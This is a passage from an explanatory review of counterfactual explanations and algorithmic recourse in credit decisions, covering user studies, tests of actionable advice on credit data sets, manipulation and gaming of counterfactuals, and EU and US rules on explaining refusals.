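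The counterfactuals also took time to read, so decisions took an average of 75 seconds with them and 57 without. Participants rated their trust in the AI at 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without, and Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the AI's accuracy of 37.5%. That may be a coincidence, because participants were rating their trust, not estimating the AI's accuracy. Participants also found the display with counterfactuals more frustrating and less useful, which could lower trust in an AI regardless of its accuracy.

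The study had only 17 participants, too few to determine how much counterfactuals reduce over-reliance. Participants also saw counterfactuals in every case, whereas Srinivasan and Thomason got better results by showing reasons against the AI's answer only when users trusted it highly.

### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual usually gives one value that would change the result, such as a debt ratio of 29. An interval counterfactual gives a range of these values, such as any debt ratio from 25 to 29. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two in an experiment with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices. Other groups saw the importance of each feature or no explanation. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at 50,000 less.

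The experiment had three parts, which measured different things:

1. Participants saw 20 houses with the AI's prediction and an explanation, and estimated the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals came closer to it than those without explanations.
2. They saw 20 more houses without predictions or explanations, and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. None of the explanations made a significant difference to either estimate.
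3. They saw the details of 30 houses and chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate each price. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations.

Interval counterfactuals therefore helped people use a prediction they were shown, but people didn't learn to predict the AI's output. The drink-driving experiment found some carry-over to new cases, but its task was simpler, with five features and two possible answers instead of ten features and a price as the answer.

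The evidence is weak for Röber and colleagues' claim that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior. Although only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations, the kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other. On the first task, the estimated benefit of single-value counterfactuals was three-quarters that of interval counterfactuals and just short of statistical significance.

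Choosing the AI was usually sensible in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so they couldn't test whether people who saw interval counterfactuals would have recognized a bad model and stopped using it. When the researchers hid three of a house's ten features, all the groups chose the AI in most cases, and the interval group no longer chose it more often than the others.

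### Explaining why the user's answer is wrong

A contrastive explanation compares two answers, as in "Why treatment A and not treatment B?", while a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input. The difference is clear when a doctor has several treatments to choose from, but less clear when there are only two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan.

The comparison should be most useful when B is the answer the user had in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts that answer. They used an invented task in which people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The system worked in four steps:

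1. An AI recommended an exercise.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of people working without help, predicted the most likely wrong answer.
3. The system compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences.
4. A language model wrote an explanation that mentioned only the differences.

One case described Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The screen showed that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI suggested pilates. The explanation given was that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates is better for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would have listed everything in favour of pilates, including points on which the two exercises don't differ.

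The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of the displays (or no help), and then five more alone. These are their scores on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five:

| Help with the 14 questions | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted wrong answer | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% |
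| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

People learned significantly more from the predicted contrast than from ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. The difference in learning was 8 points, or less than half a question out of five. Buçinca and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long the benefit lasts.

The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable than the others. The researchers removed AI-assisted participants who got fewer than 20% of answers right or kept choosing the same exercise, but they don't report applying this rule to the group without AI. Removing the weakest participants from only some groups would make those groups look better.

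The design also limits what the experiment can show about catching mistakes. The AI was wrong on about four of the 14 questions. On those, it recommended the wrong exercise that people were predicted to choose and contrasted it with another wrong one, so someone who trusted the comparison would have had only wrong exercises to choose from. Buçinca and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which people were given reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced their reliance on a language model's wrong answers.

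### Do technical measures match people's ratings?

Because trials with people are slow and expensive, researchers usually judge counterfactuals by measures a computer can calculate, such as how many features change and by how much. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such measures with the ratings of 167 people. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They judged whether each one was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction was accurate.

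Across all 85, only one measure was clearly related to the combined ratings. It compares how close the changed case is to real examples with the new result and to examples with other results. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, so it accounts for about 9% of the differences in them. The other correlations were below 0.1. Combining measures didn't reliably improve the predictions, and using more than three or four made them worse in the example the researchers examined most closely.

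The relationships also changed direction between data sets. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. But their rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If they didn't, both preferences would be the other way round, though a rule that worked for one data set would still fail for the other.

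Part of the mismatch may come from the ratings themselves, because participants agreed little with one another and no formula can closely match a judgment that varies so much from person to person. The study also used 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships.

Choudhury and colleagues asked people to choose between counterfactuals instead of rating them. In a pilot, 20 people imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and picked one of two ways to get it. The researchers selected pairs on which the standard distance measure disagreed with one based on their own estimates of how hard each change was. People chose the option that was nearer by the standard measure about 63% of the time, so the researchers' measure matched their choices only about 37% of the time. These figures don't apply to pairs on which the two measures agree.

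In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews of about an hour. The researchers used each person's choices in the first interview to estimate how difficult that person considered each kind of change. In the second, participants chose between an option that was easier by their own standards and one that was nearer by the standard measure, and they chose the easier one 80% of the time. They also had limits on the changes they could make, and one said a raise of more than 20% would require a new job. They didn't care whether a target was a round number, choosing $5,500 about as often as a figure like $5,257.29.

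The researchers combined the personal difficulty estimates with these limits in a model that predicted 84% of choices correctly (27 of 32). These choices came from the same interviews that they had used to develop the model. The result is too close to 80%, and based on too few cases, to show that adding the limits improved the predictions.

These studies measure which explanations people like, which matters if people wouldn't read the alternative. But people rating a counterfactual can't tell whether it is true of the model unless they can run the model. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out, an explanation can be readable and persuasive but misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Ratings also can't show whether people would catch a wrong prediction. Lee and Chew's participants trusted the AI more when they saw the display that led them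 to accept more of its mistakes. Participants in the credit study didn't have to raise their income or pay off a debt, so their choices show which advice they preferred but not whether they could follow it.

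## Tests on data sets of whether people can act on the advice

Researchers use records of past applicants to test how often refused applicants could act on a counterfactual. They train a model on the records, find the people it refuses, and check which changes would both reverse the refusal and be possible in real life.

### True advice that an applicant can't use

All three counterfactuals in the loan example are true, but each could be useless to a particular applicant. Reaching five years in the job would take another three years. The applicant's employer may refuse the raise needed to reach an income of $52,000. Someone with no money left at the end of the month may be unable to get the debt ratio down to 29. If the model also used age, a counterfactual could require the applicant to be younger.

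Barocas and colleagues argue that advice of this kind relies on easily overlooked assumptions, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who needs a higher income could ask for a raise, work longer hours or change jobs, and these affect the other features differently. Waiting for a raise also adds to the years in the job. After one more year, an income of $48,000 would be enough in the loan example, if the debt ratio stayed at 35. Changing jobs reduces the years in the job and so raises the income needed, but an applicant who is advised only about income and debts would not be warned of this.

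Another assumption is that the spread of the data, which sets the usual distance measure, also shows how hard a change is for the applicant. Advice can conflict with a person's other needs. For example, someone who needs a new employer's health insurance is unlikely to stay in their old job to get a loan.

Real lenders also set interest rates. A counterfactual for an expensive loan doesn't help an applicant who can afford only a cheap one, and a lender could choose to explain how to get the loan that earns it the most. A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues call collecting this information a privacy disaster. Explanations meant to increase people's autonomy could then reduce it.

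### Refusals that no permitted change can reverse

Sometimes there is no useful advice to give. A prediction is fixed if the model gives the same result for every profile the person could reach. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, illustrate this with 150 invented applicants and a model that uses only two facts:

| Applied before? | Aged 60 or over? | Would repay | Would not repay | Most accurate decision |
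|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Lend |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Lend |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Lend |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

The 42 people in the last row can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so the model will always refuse them, including the 15 who would repay. A counterfactual search that ignored these limits would still find a counterfactual for each of them, such as being 59 years old.

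To detect fixed predictions, Kothari and colleagues build a reachable set, which is a list of every profile a person could have after a permitted change:

1. Write down the limits on each feature and the links between features. For example, age can't fall, and two more years of account history make a person two years older.
2. Find the smallest permitted change and add the resulting profile to the list.
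3. Rule out that change and search again, until there are no permitted changes left.
4. Run the model on every profile in the list. If it refuses all of them, the prediction is fixed.

The list can be very long, so the method handles unrelated groups of features separately and combines the results. If the search has to stop early without finding an approval, the result is inconclusive. The same list can be used with any model.

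The researchers applied this to three public data sets on credit. They tested logistic regression, which has the same form as the loan formula, and two methods that combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of refused applicants with a fixed prediction:

| Data set | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
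| German Credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest ranked applicants by risk about equally well, but the random forest left many more people without recourse. A lender could therefore reduce the problem by choosing, among similarly accurate models, the one that gives the most people recourse. It would have to test the exact model it planned to use, because an XGBoost model in a later study of the same data left 53.1% of refused applicants without recourse.

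These percentages account only for limits that apply to everyone, such as being unable to get younger. Individual applicants face more limits, so Kothari and colleagues recommend using the test to identify harmful models and not to certify safe ones. The method also requires discrete features, so they sorted incomes and similar amounts into categories before training the models. A lender whose model used exact amounts might get different results.

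A fixed refusal can be correct, since most of the 42 people in the example wouldn't repay. But a lender that always refuses the same people can't find out which refusals were mistakes.

Ordinary tools for generating advice often fail to detect these cases. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, which searches for several varied counterfactuals, and an older tool for linear models. Between 2.2% and 57.7% of refused applicants got advice that broke at least one of the limits, depending on the data, tool and model. On the FICO data with XGBoost, DiCE gave impossible advice to 42.1% and found no advice for another 21.1% who had a way to get the loan.

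Simple checks don't prevent impossible advice. When the researchers enforced only whole numbers and the permitted direction of each change, almost 99% of the people the logistic regression rejected seemed to have recourse. When they enforced all the limits, 22.2% had no recourse. Much of the impossible advice suggested values that several features can't take together, and about 27% of people got advice that changed five or more features. An applicant might follow part of such advice for months before discovering that the rest is impossible.

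### Reasons without recourse

US lenders have to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), lenders typically choose these reasons with methods such as SHAP and LIME. The researchers tested how often the reasons chosen this way include anything the applicant could act on to get the loan.

Their measure, the responsiveness score, is the share of permitted changes to one feature that would reverse the refusal. In their invented example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one. It would also approve them with a guarantor, whatever the number of loans. The score is 2/3 for the number of loans, 1 for the guarantor and 0 for age.

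The researchers gave each refused applicant a list of the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The table shows how many lists contained no feature that could reverse the refusal by itself:

| Data set and model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 92.7% | 77.3% |
| FICO, XGBoost | 93.2% | 82.3% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.1% |
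| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 65.5% | 46.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 41.8% | 43.3% |

SHAP and LIME account for only part of the failures. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 41.0% of refused applicants could have got the loan by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change at least two, and 22.2% had predictions they could not change. Even a perfect list would therefore have failed 59.0% of them by this measure. SHAP named a usable feature for 22.7% of all refused applicants and LIME for 7.3%, which is a little over half and fewer than one in five, respectively, of those who had such a feature.

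The test is also strict, because a feature counts as useless if changing it works only when another feature is changed too. Some applicants who needed two changes may have had both features on their list, but the list wouldn't have shown that they needed to change both, or by how much.

On the FICO data with logistic regression, removing features that nobody can change reduced SHAP's failure rate only from 77.3% to 70.3%. A feature that people can change in principle may still make no difference to a particular refusal.

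Cheon and colleagues propose listing only features with a responsiveness score above zero, so every listed feature can be changed in a way that reverses the refusal. However, most of the refused FICO applicants would get no list. For fixed predictions, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators instead. Withholding it would be a mistake for an applicant who wanted to contest the decision, because a feature that nobody can change, such as race, may be the evidence of discrimination.

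Even a usable feature can mislead if a SHAP or LIME list gives no direction or amount. In a version of Give Me Some Credit with exact amounts, one applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved this person at 66%, denied them at 55%, and approved them again at anything below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of the lists named even one feature that would lead to approval if changed in the expected direction by any amount beyond some threshold.

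Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic for a real credit model to learn, or be allowed to learn, that a lower income helps an applicant. The model in this test was an ordinary XGBoost model trained on public data. A lender could prevent a model from learning such patterns during training, which would make advice safer for people who can't meet a target exactly.

### When one change causes another

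A counterfactual normally keeps everything else constant, but the world often doesn't. The refused applicant has an income of $40,000 and a debt ratio of 35, which means debt payments of $14,000 a year. If those payments stay the same, a higher income also lowers the debt ratio. At about $44,700, the ratio is 31.3 and the score reaches zero:

0.5 + 0.05 × 44.7 − 0.10 × 31.3 + 0.20 × 2 ≈ 0

A raise of $4,700 is therefore enough, and the advised raise of $12,000 is far more than the applicant needs. Under the same assumption, an income of about $48,200 would be enough for an applicant who changes employers, even though their years in the job fall to zero. Without that assumption, the bank would refuse this applicant even at $52,000.

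Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, make this objection to counterfactual advice in general. In their example, a bank lends if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short. The ordinary counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

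1. Work out what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the applicant has $2,500 more than the salary alone would predict.
2. Set the salary to the new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. Savings become 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

Salary plus five times savings now comes to exactly $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Side effects can also make advice fail. For example, moving a rice paddy to higher ground to improve the harvest also makes it colder, which may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual reliably produces the profile it describes only if those features don't influence any others.

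They then compared ordinary counterfactual advice with causal advice on the German Credit data. One refused applicant, a 32-year-old man, wanted to borrow 1,938 over 24 months. The ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. Across 50 refused people, ordinary advice required 39% more effort than causal advice when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

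The researchers had already proved that, by their own measure, ordinary advice can't take less effort to follow than the best causal advice, so the direction of this result was certain. Nobody followed the advice in the experiment, which shows only how large the difference is if their causal model is right. To build that model, they assumed which features influence which and estimated the strength of each influence from the data.

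Causal advice requires knowing which features influence which others, and by how much. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that lenders rarely know either, and their survey adds that observational data alone can't provide the answer. A bank's records may show that people with high incomes have low debt ratios, but not whether a raise would lower this applicant's ratio. Some people take on a bigger car loan after a raise. If this applicant's debt payments rose in proportion to income, the applicant really would need $52,000.

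Wachter and colleagues treat a counterfactual as a description of the model alone, which is enough to explain a past refusal. A bank that offers the same statement as advice also makes the causal claim that the other features will stay as they are. A cautious bank could at least account for features linked by arithmetic, such as income and the debt ratio.

### How advice expires

Suppose the applicant follows the advice exactly and earns $52,000, while everything else, including the debt ratio, stays the same. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model, and the constant in the formula drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The score is now −0.3, a 43% chance of repayment, and the bank refuses the applicant again.

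Robust methods try to prevent this by looking for changes that would still work if the model shifted somewhat. In the example, the applicant could be advised to earn $58,000, which could still be enough with the lower constant. If the bank never changed the model, the applicant wouldn't have needed the extra $6,000 to be approved. Other robust methods allow for errors in the applicant's data or for people who don't quite reach the target.

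Advice can fail even if the model stays the same, because an applicant's circumstances can change while they carry it out. In the loan example, rising interest rates might push the debt ratio from 35 to 37 while the applicant worked towards $52,000. The score would then be −0.2, and the bank would refuse. De Toni, Teso and colleagues simulated such trends with both invented and realistic data in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024). Three methods designed to be robust became less reliable as the trend grew stronger.

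De Toni and colleagues prove that a method can find the best advice for a particular individual only if chance plays no part in what happens next. Their own method recommends changes that should work for similar people at a stated future date. It performed better in the simulations, but it needs a good forecast of how people's circumstances will change, so a bank that failed to foresee a recession would still give bad advice.

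The alternative is for the bank to bear the risk. Barocas and colleagues describe a proposal by Wachter and colleagues to have the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who reached $52,000 would get the loan whatever the new model predicted. This protects people who have already spent months on the advice, but the bank might have to lend to someone who has become less likely to repay. Limiting the promise to a stated period would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't protect applicants who need longer to carry out the advice.

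### Manipulated advice and improved scores

A lender could also deliberately give some people easier advice than others. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* shows that someone can train a model so that an auditor who runs the ordinary search finds equally difficult routes to approval for two groups, such as men and women. After a small change to the input, the same search finds routes that are 2 to 20 times shorter for the favoured group. The researchers demonstrated this on data about loans and violent crime, with no loss of accuracy.

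The weakness affects searches that move in small steps and can get stuck at different solutions. Manipulation was harder when the search started with random noise, could change fewer features, or used a simpler model. However, a search that can change fewer features could miss the one change an applicant is able to make. The study measured difficulty as distance in the data, so a change that is "20 times shorter" doesn't necessarily take 20 times less work.

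Applicants can mislead the bank as well. Suppose a relative pays off some of an applicant's debts, and the applicant privately promises to pay the relative back. The debt ratio on file falls to 29 and the bank lends, but the applicant owes as much as before. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as one way to increase a bank balance, which could also raise the score without making repayment more likely.

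Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions. The bank expects people to change a feature in one way, but they change it in another. Barocas and colleagues argue that the only sure defence is to predict from features that cause repayment, which requires the same scarce causal knowledge as good advice. Reachable sets can help with part of the problem. If the permitted changes include only tricks, an approval within the set shows that people could game the model.

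None of these data sets can show whether people who followed the advice would repay, because they record what happened to borrowers in their original circumstances, not after a raise or a loan from a relative. When researchers call advice valid, they mean that the model would approve the new profile.

### What one particular person can change

Most tests treat income, savings and similar features as changeable for everyone. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, instead let each person rule out some features (a "hard" limit) and rank the rest by difficulty (a "soft" limit).

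Their main test used artificial loan data based on the German Credit data set, with four features that people could change: income, savings, the size of the loan and its duration. They compared an exact method, which knew the true causal relationships, with a much faster one that approximated them. The exact method accepted only plausible results, meaning profiles at least as likely in the data as the person's original one.

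| Features each person could change | Exact method: advice worked | Fast method: advice worked | Fast method: result was plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people could change only one feature, the exact method could help just 22% of them. The fast method still gave advice to most people, but the advice usually led to an unlikely profile, such as a very high income for someone of that age and education. Reporting only the share of advice that worked would make the fast method look almost unaffected by limits on what people can change.

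The researchers chose at random which features each person could change, because they had no data on real preferences. The table therefore shows how much personal limits affect recourse, not how many real applicants have it. On Give Me Some Credit, where the features came from real applicants, the fast method's success rate fell from 88.0% to 75.3% when they applied the random limits.

Rankings did less damage than outright exclusions. Without rankings, the fast method told 85.2% of people to change the feature they least wanted to. In one version with rankings, this fell to 2.9%, but the share of plausible results also fell, from 88.6% to 53.2%. A ranking also doesn't show whether changing the lowest-ranked feature is unpleasant or impossible, so Budde and colleagues want lenders to ask people which changes they would dislike and which they can't make before generating any advice.

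They also tested whether unequal limits could stay hidden from a fairness audit. They gave the simulated applicants a race that had no effect on their finances or on the model's predictions, and made 90% of white applicants, but only 5% of the others, likely to be able to change income and savings. Gaps appeared in the effort required and the plausibility of the results, and non-white women did worst. The researchers invented this pattern, so it isn't evidence about real borrowers, but it shows that auditors could miss such gaps if they assumed that everyone can change the same things.

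### Who has to change

Even with better advice, the person the bank refused still has to do the work of following it. Budde and colleagues quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who ask what happens if the people who most often need recourse also have the least time, energy, money and social connections to pursue it.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that recourse usually begins only once the target, such as credit, admission or a job, is fixed. Ji would first ask how that target came to seem worth pursuing and whether people can still revise or contest it. The objection matters more for a student choosing a career with an AI system's help than for someone who needs a car to get to work. But even a loan applicant who is advised to stay in one job for three more years might ask why the bank rewards this, since the advice treats that rule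 as given.

Defenders of recourse can reply that people have to plan their lives around institutions they can't quickly change. Ji reports that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano defend recourse because it gives people a lasting ability to reverse unfavourable decisions in many circumstances, not just a single refusal. The survey by Karimi and colleagues also links recourse to the ability to act over time. Criticism of a bank's rules may be justified, but it doesn't help an applicant decide what to do this year. An applicant who knows that five years in the job will be enough can stay, rent a home in the meantime, or try another bank.

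This defence works only when people really have recourse. An applicant with a fixed refusal can plan only to go elsewhere, and a three-year plan is of little use if the bank changes its model in the second year. Protecting people's ability to plan therefore gives lenders duties too, such as testing for fixed predictions before using a model and honouring their advice for a stated time. Barocas and colleagues go further and suggest considering a legal duty to give advice in the applicant's best interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

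Budde and colleagues want governments or other third parties to help people who can't make the necessary changes alone. This would use public money, so they think it needs public debate. It could also give people a reason to exaggerate their limits, whereas they have no reason to do so when all they get is advice that suits them.

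## What laws and courts require a refused person to be told

The law partly determines whether a refused applicant sees a counterfactual, a list of reasons or nothing. European Union law treats an explanation mainly as a means of contesting a decision. US law requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit, but the requirement doesn't come with a right to have the refusal reviewed.

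### A refused phone contract

A woman whom the court papers call CK wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Her attempt to find out why led to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. The dispute had already gone through four stages:

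1. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.
2. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it hadn't already told her. In October 2019, a federal court ruled against it.
3. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce that judgment. The city refused because it thought the company had told her enough, although it had told her nothing new since the judgment.
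4. CK took the city to a Vienna court, which in 2022 asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score showing very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore wanted CK to be able to check whether the explanation was true. An expert it appointed thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

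### The right to contest

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

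Article 22 allows an organisation to automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

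The right to contest therefore depends on how the bank decides. If a loan officer really weighs the case, Article 22 doesn't normally cover the refusal, however much the information on screen influenced the officer. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. So an agency such as Dun & Bradstreet can't avoid the rules by arguing that it only calculated the score and another company refused the contract.

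In CK's case, the CJEU held that the main purpose of the information required by Article 15 is to let people use their rights under Article 22, because someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively. It said Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result it produced.

That standard requires an explanation that CK can understand. The explanation doesn't have to prove a mistake, and theorems by Freiesleben and colleagues show that a counterfactual often can't.

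### Why disclosing the algorithm isn't enough

The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. According to the CJEU, a complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company still has to give an explanation if its system is complex.

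A patient applicant could work through the formula in the loan example, but not a model with hundreds of inputs. A bank that sent a refused applicant the full code for such a model would explain very little. The ruling doesn't stop a company from providing its formula, but under the guidelines that the CJEU quotes, the company doesn't have to disclose the full algorithm.

According to the CJEU, if CK never received the profile that the operator relied on, she can demand it as part of her own data. She can also demand an explanation of why that profile differs from the favorable one she was given.

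### How far the ruling endorses counterfactuals

One paragraph of the judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual, though the judgment doesn't use the word. It says that, for profiling of the kind CK faced, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

The passage gives companies a good argument for using counterfactuals but doesn't require them to. "Could" leaves the decision to the national court, and "inter alia" (among other things) allows other kinds of explanation. The passage also doesn't specify whether the different data should be the closest that would change the result, whether the person must be able to achieve them, or how many examples a company should give.

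A single counterfactual might not satisfy the ruling, which requires people to be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. An applicant who hears only that an income of $52,000 would have been enough doesn't learn that the bank also used the debt ratio. A bank would be more likely to comply if it listed all the inputs and then gave one or more counterfactuals.

The expert gave CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of her data. A company that gave only actionable counterfactuals would leave out her age and sex, even though these could help her contest the refusal, which is the purpose the CJEU had in mind.

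### What happens to trade secrets

The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in an Austrian law, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

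Under this procedure, a judge could compare CK's score with other people's without showing CK their files. This would give her some protection against a false explanation, which she would have trouble detecting alone. But she would have to rely on the judge, or the judge's expert, to notice anything wrong in documents she couldn't read.

### New rules for consumer credit

Borrowers in the EU gained a more specific right on 20 November 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, began to apply. Article 18 covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a loan officer's involvement doesn't remove the right. A consumer can ask the lender for:

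- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to state their own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell them about their right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. An applicant whose file shows a debt ratio of 35 instead of 28 can therefore ask for a review without first proving that Article 22 applies.

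The directive takes effect through national laws. Ireland has new regulations, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), and dawn.fi's *"Osta nyt, maksa myöhemmin" -maksutavoille uudet säännöt* (2026) reports that Finnish consumers now have all three rights. Austria passed its law in May 2026, six months after the deadline but in time for the November start. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The New Consumer Credit Law Amendment Act 2026 (VerKRÄG 2026)* (2026) says that countries may not, in principle, depart from the directive in the areas it regulates, even to help consumers. A government might therefore not be free to make counterfactuals compulsory for these loans.

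The European consumer credit rules now cover many small and interest-free loans, and larger ones up to €100,000. They don't cover mortgages (caleaeuropeana.ro, *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie*, 2026), so Aisha, whose mortgage refusal Huang and Grote discuss, would have to rely on other rules for an explanation.

The right to a review does not guarantee a loan. Article 18 allows lenders to lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. Dawn.fi reports that in Finland, a lender that approves a loan without a proper assessment can lose its interest and fees. Article 18 provides no matching compensation for people who are wrongly refused, so a reviewer who is unsure may find it safer to uphold the refusal.

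### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, that person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

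Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. But it contains no right to a review, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc published an analysis arguing that its practical effect may be limited because it overlaps with the GDPR. The new credit directive limits its effect further for ordinary loans.

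In July 2026, the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Whether this delays Article 86 depends on three provisions, which have to be read together:

1. The amended text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its own starting date is still the Act's general one, 2 August 2026.
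2. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, as the timeline in FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) makes clear. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.
3. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

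Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but a refused applicant probably can't use it yet. A bank could decline to answer under Article 111, because every credit model in use in December 2026 predates the December 2027 cutoff. The applicant could reply that lawmakers left Article 86 out of the postponement and that Annex III already names credit assessment. That argument has to overcome the plain wording of Article 111, which limits the whole Act and not just Chapter III. The exemption could also last beyond 2027, since a bank that never significantly redesigns its model might never come under Article 86.

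### Principal reasons in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons. Telling applicants that they didn't reach the required score isn't specific enough. This requirement applies to both human and automated decisions, and applicants don't have to show that they plan to challenge the refusal.

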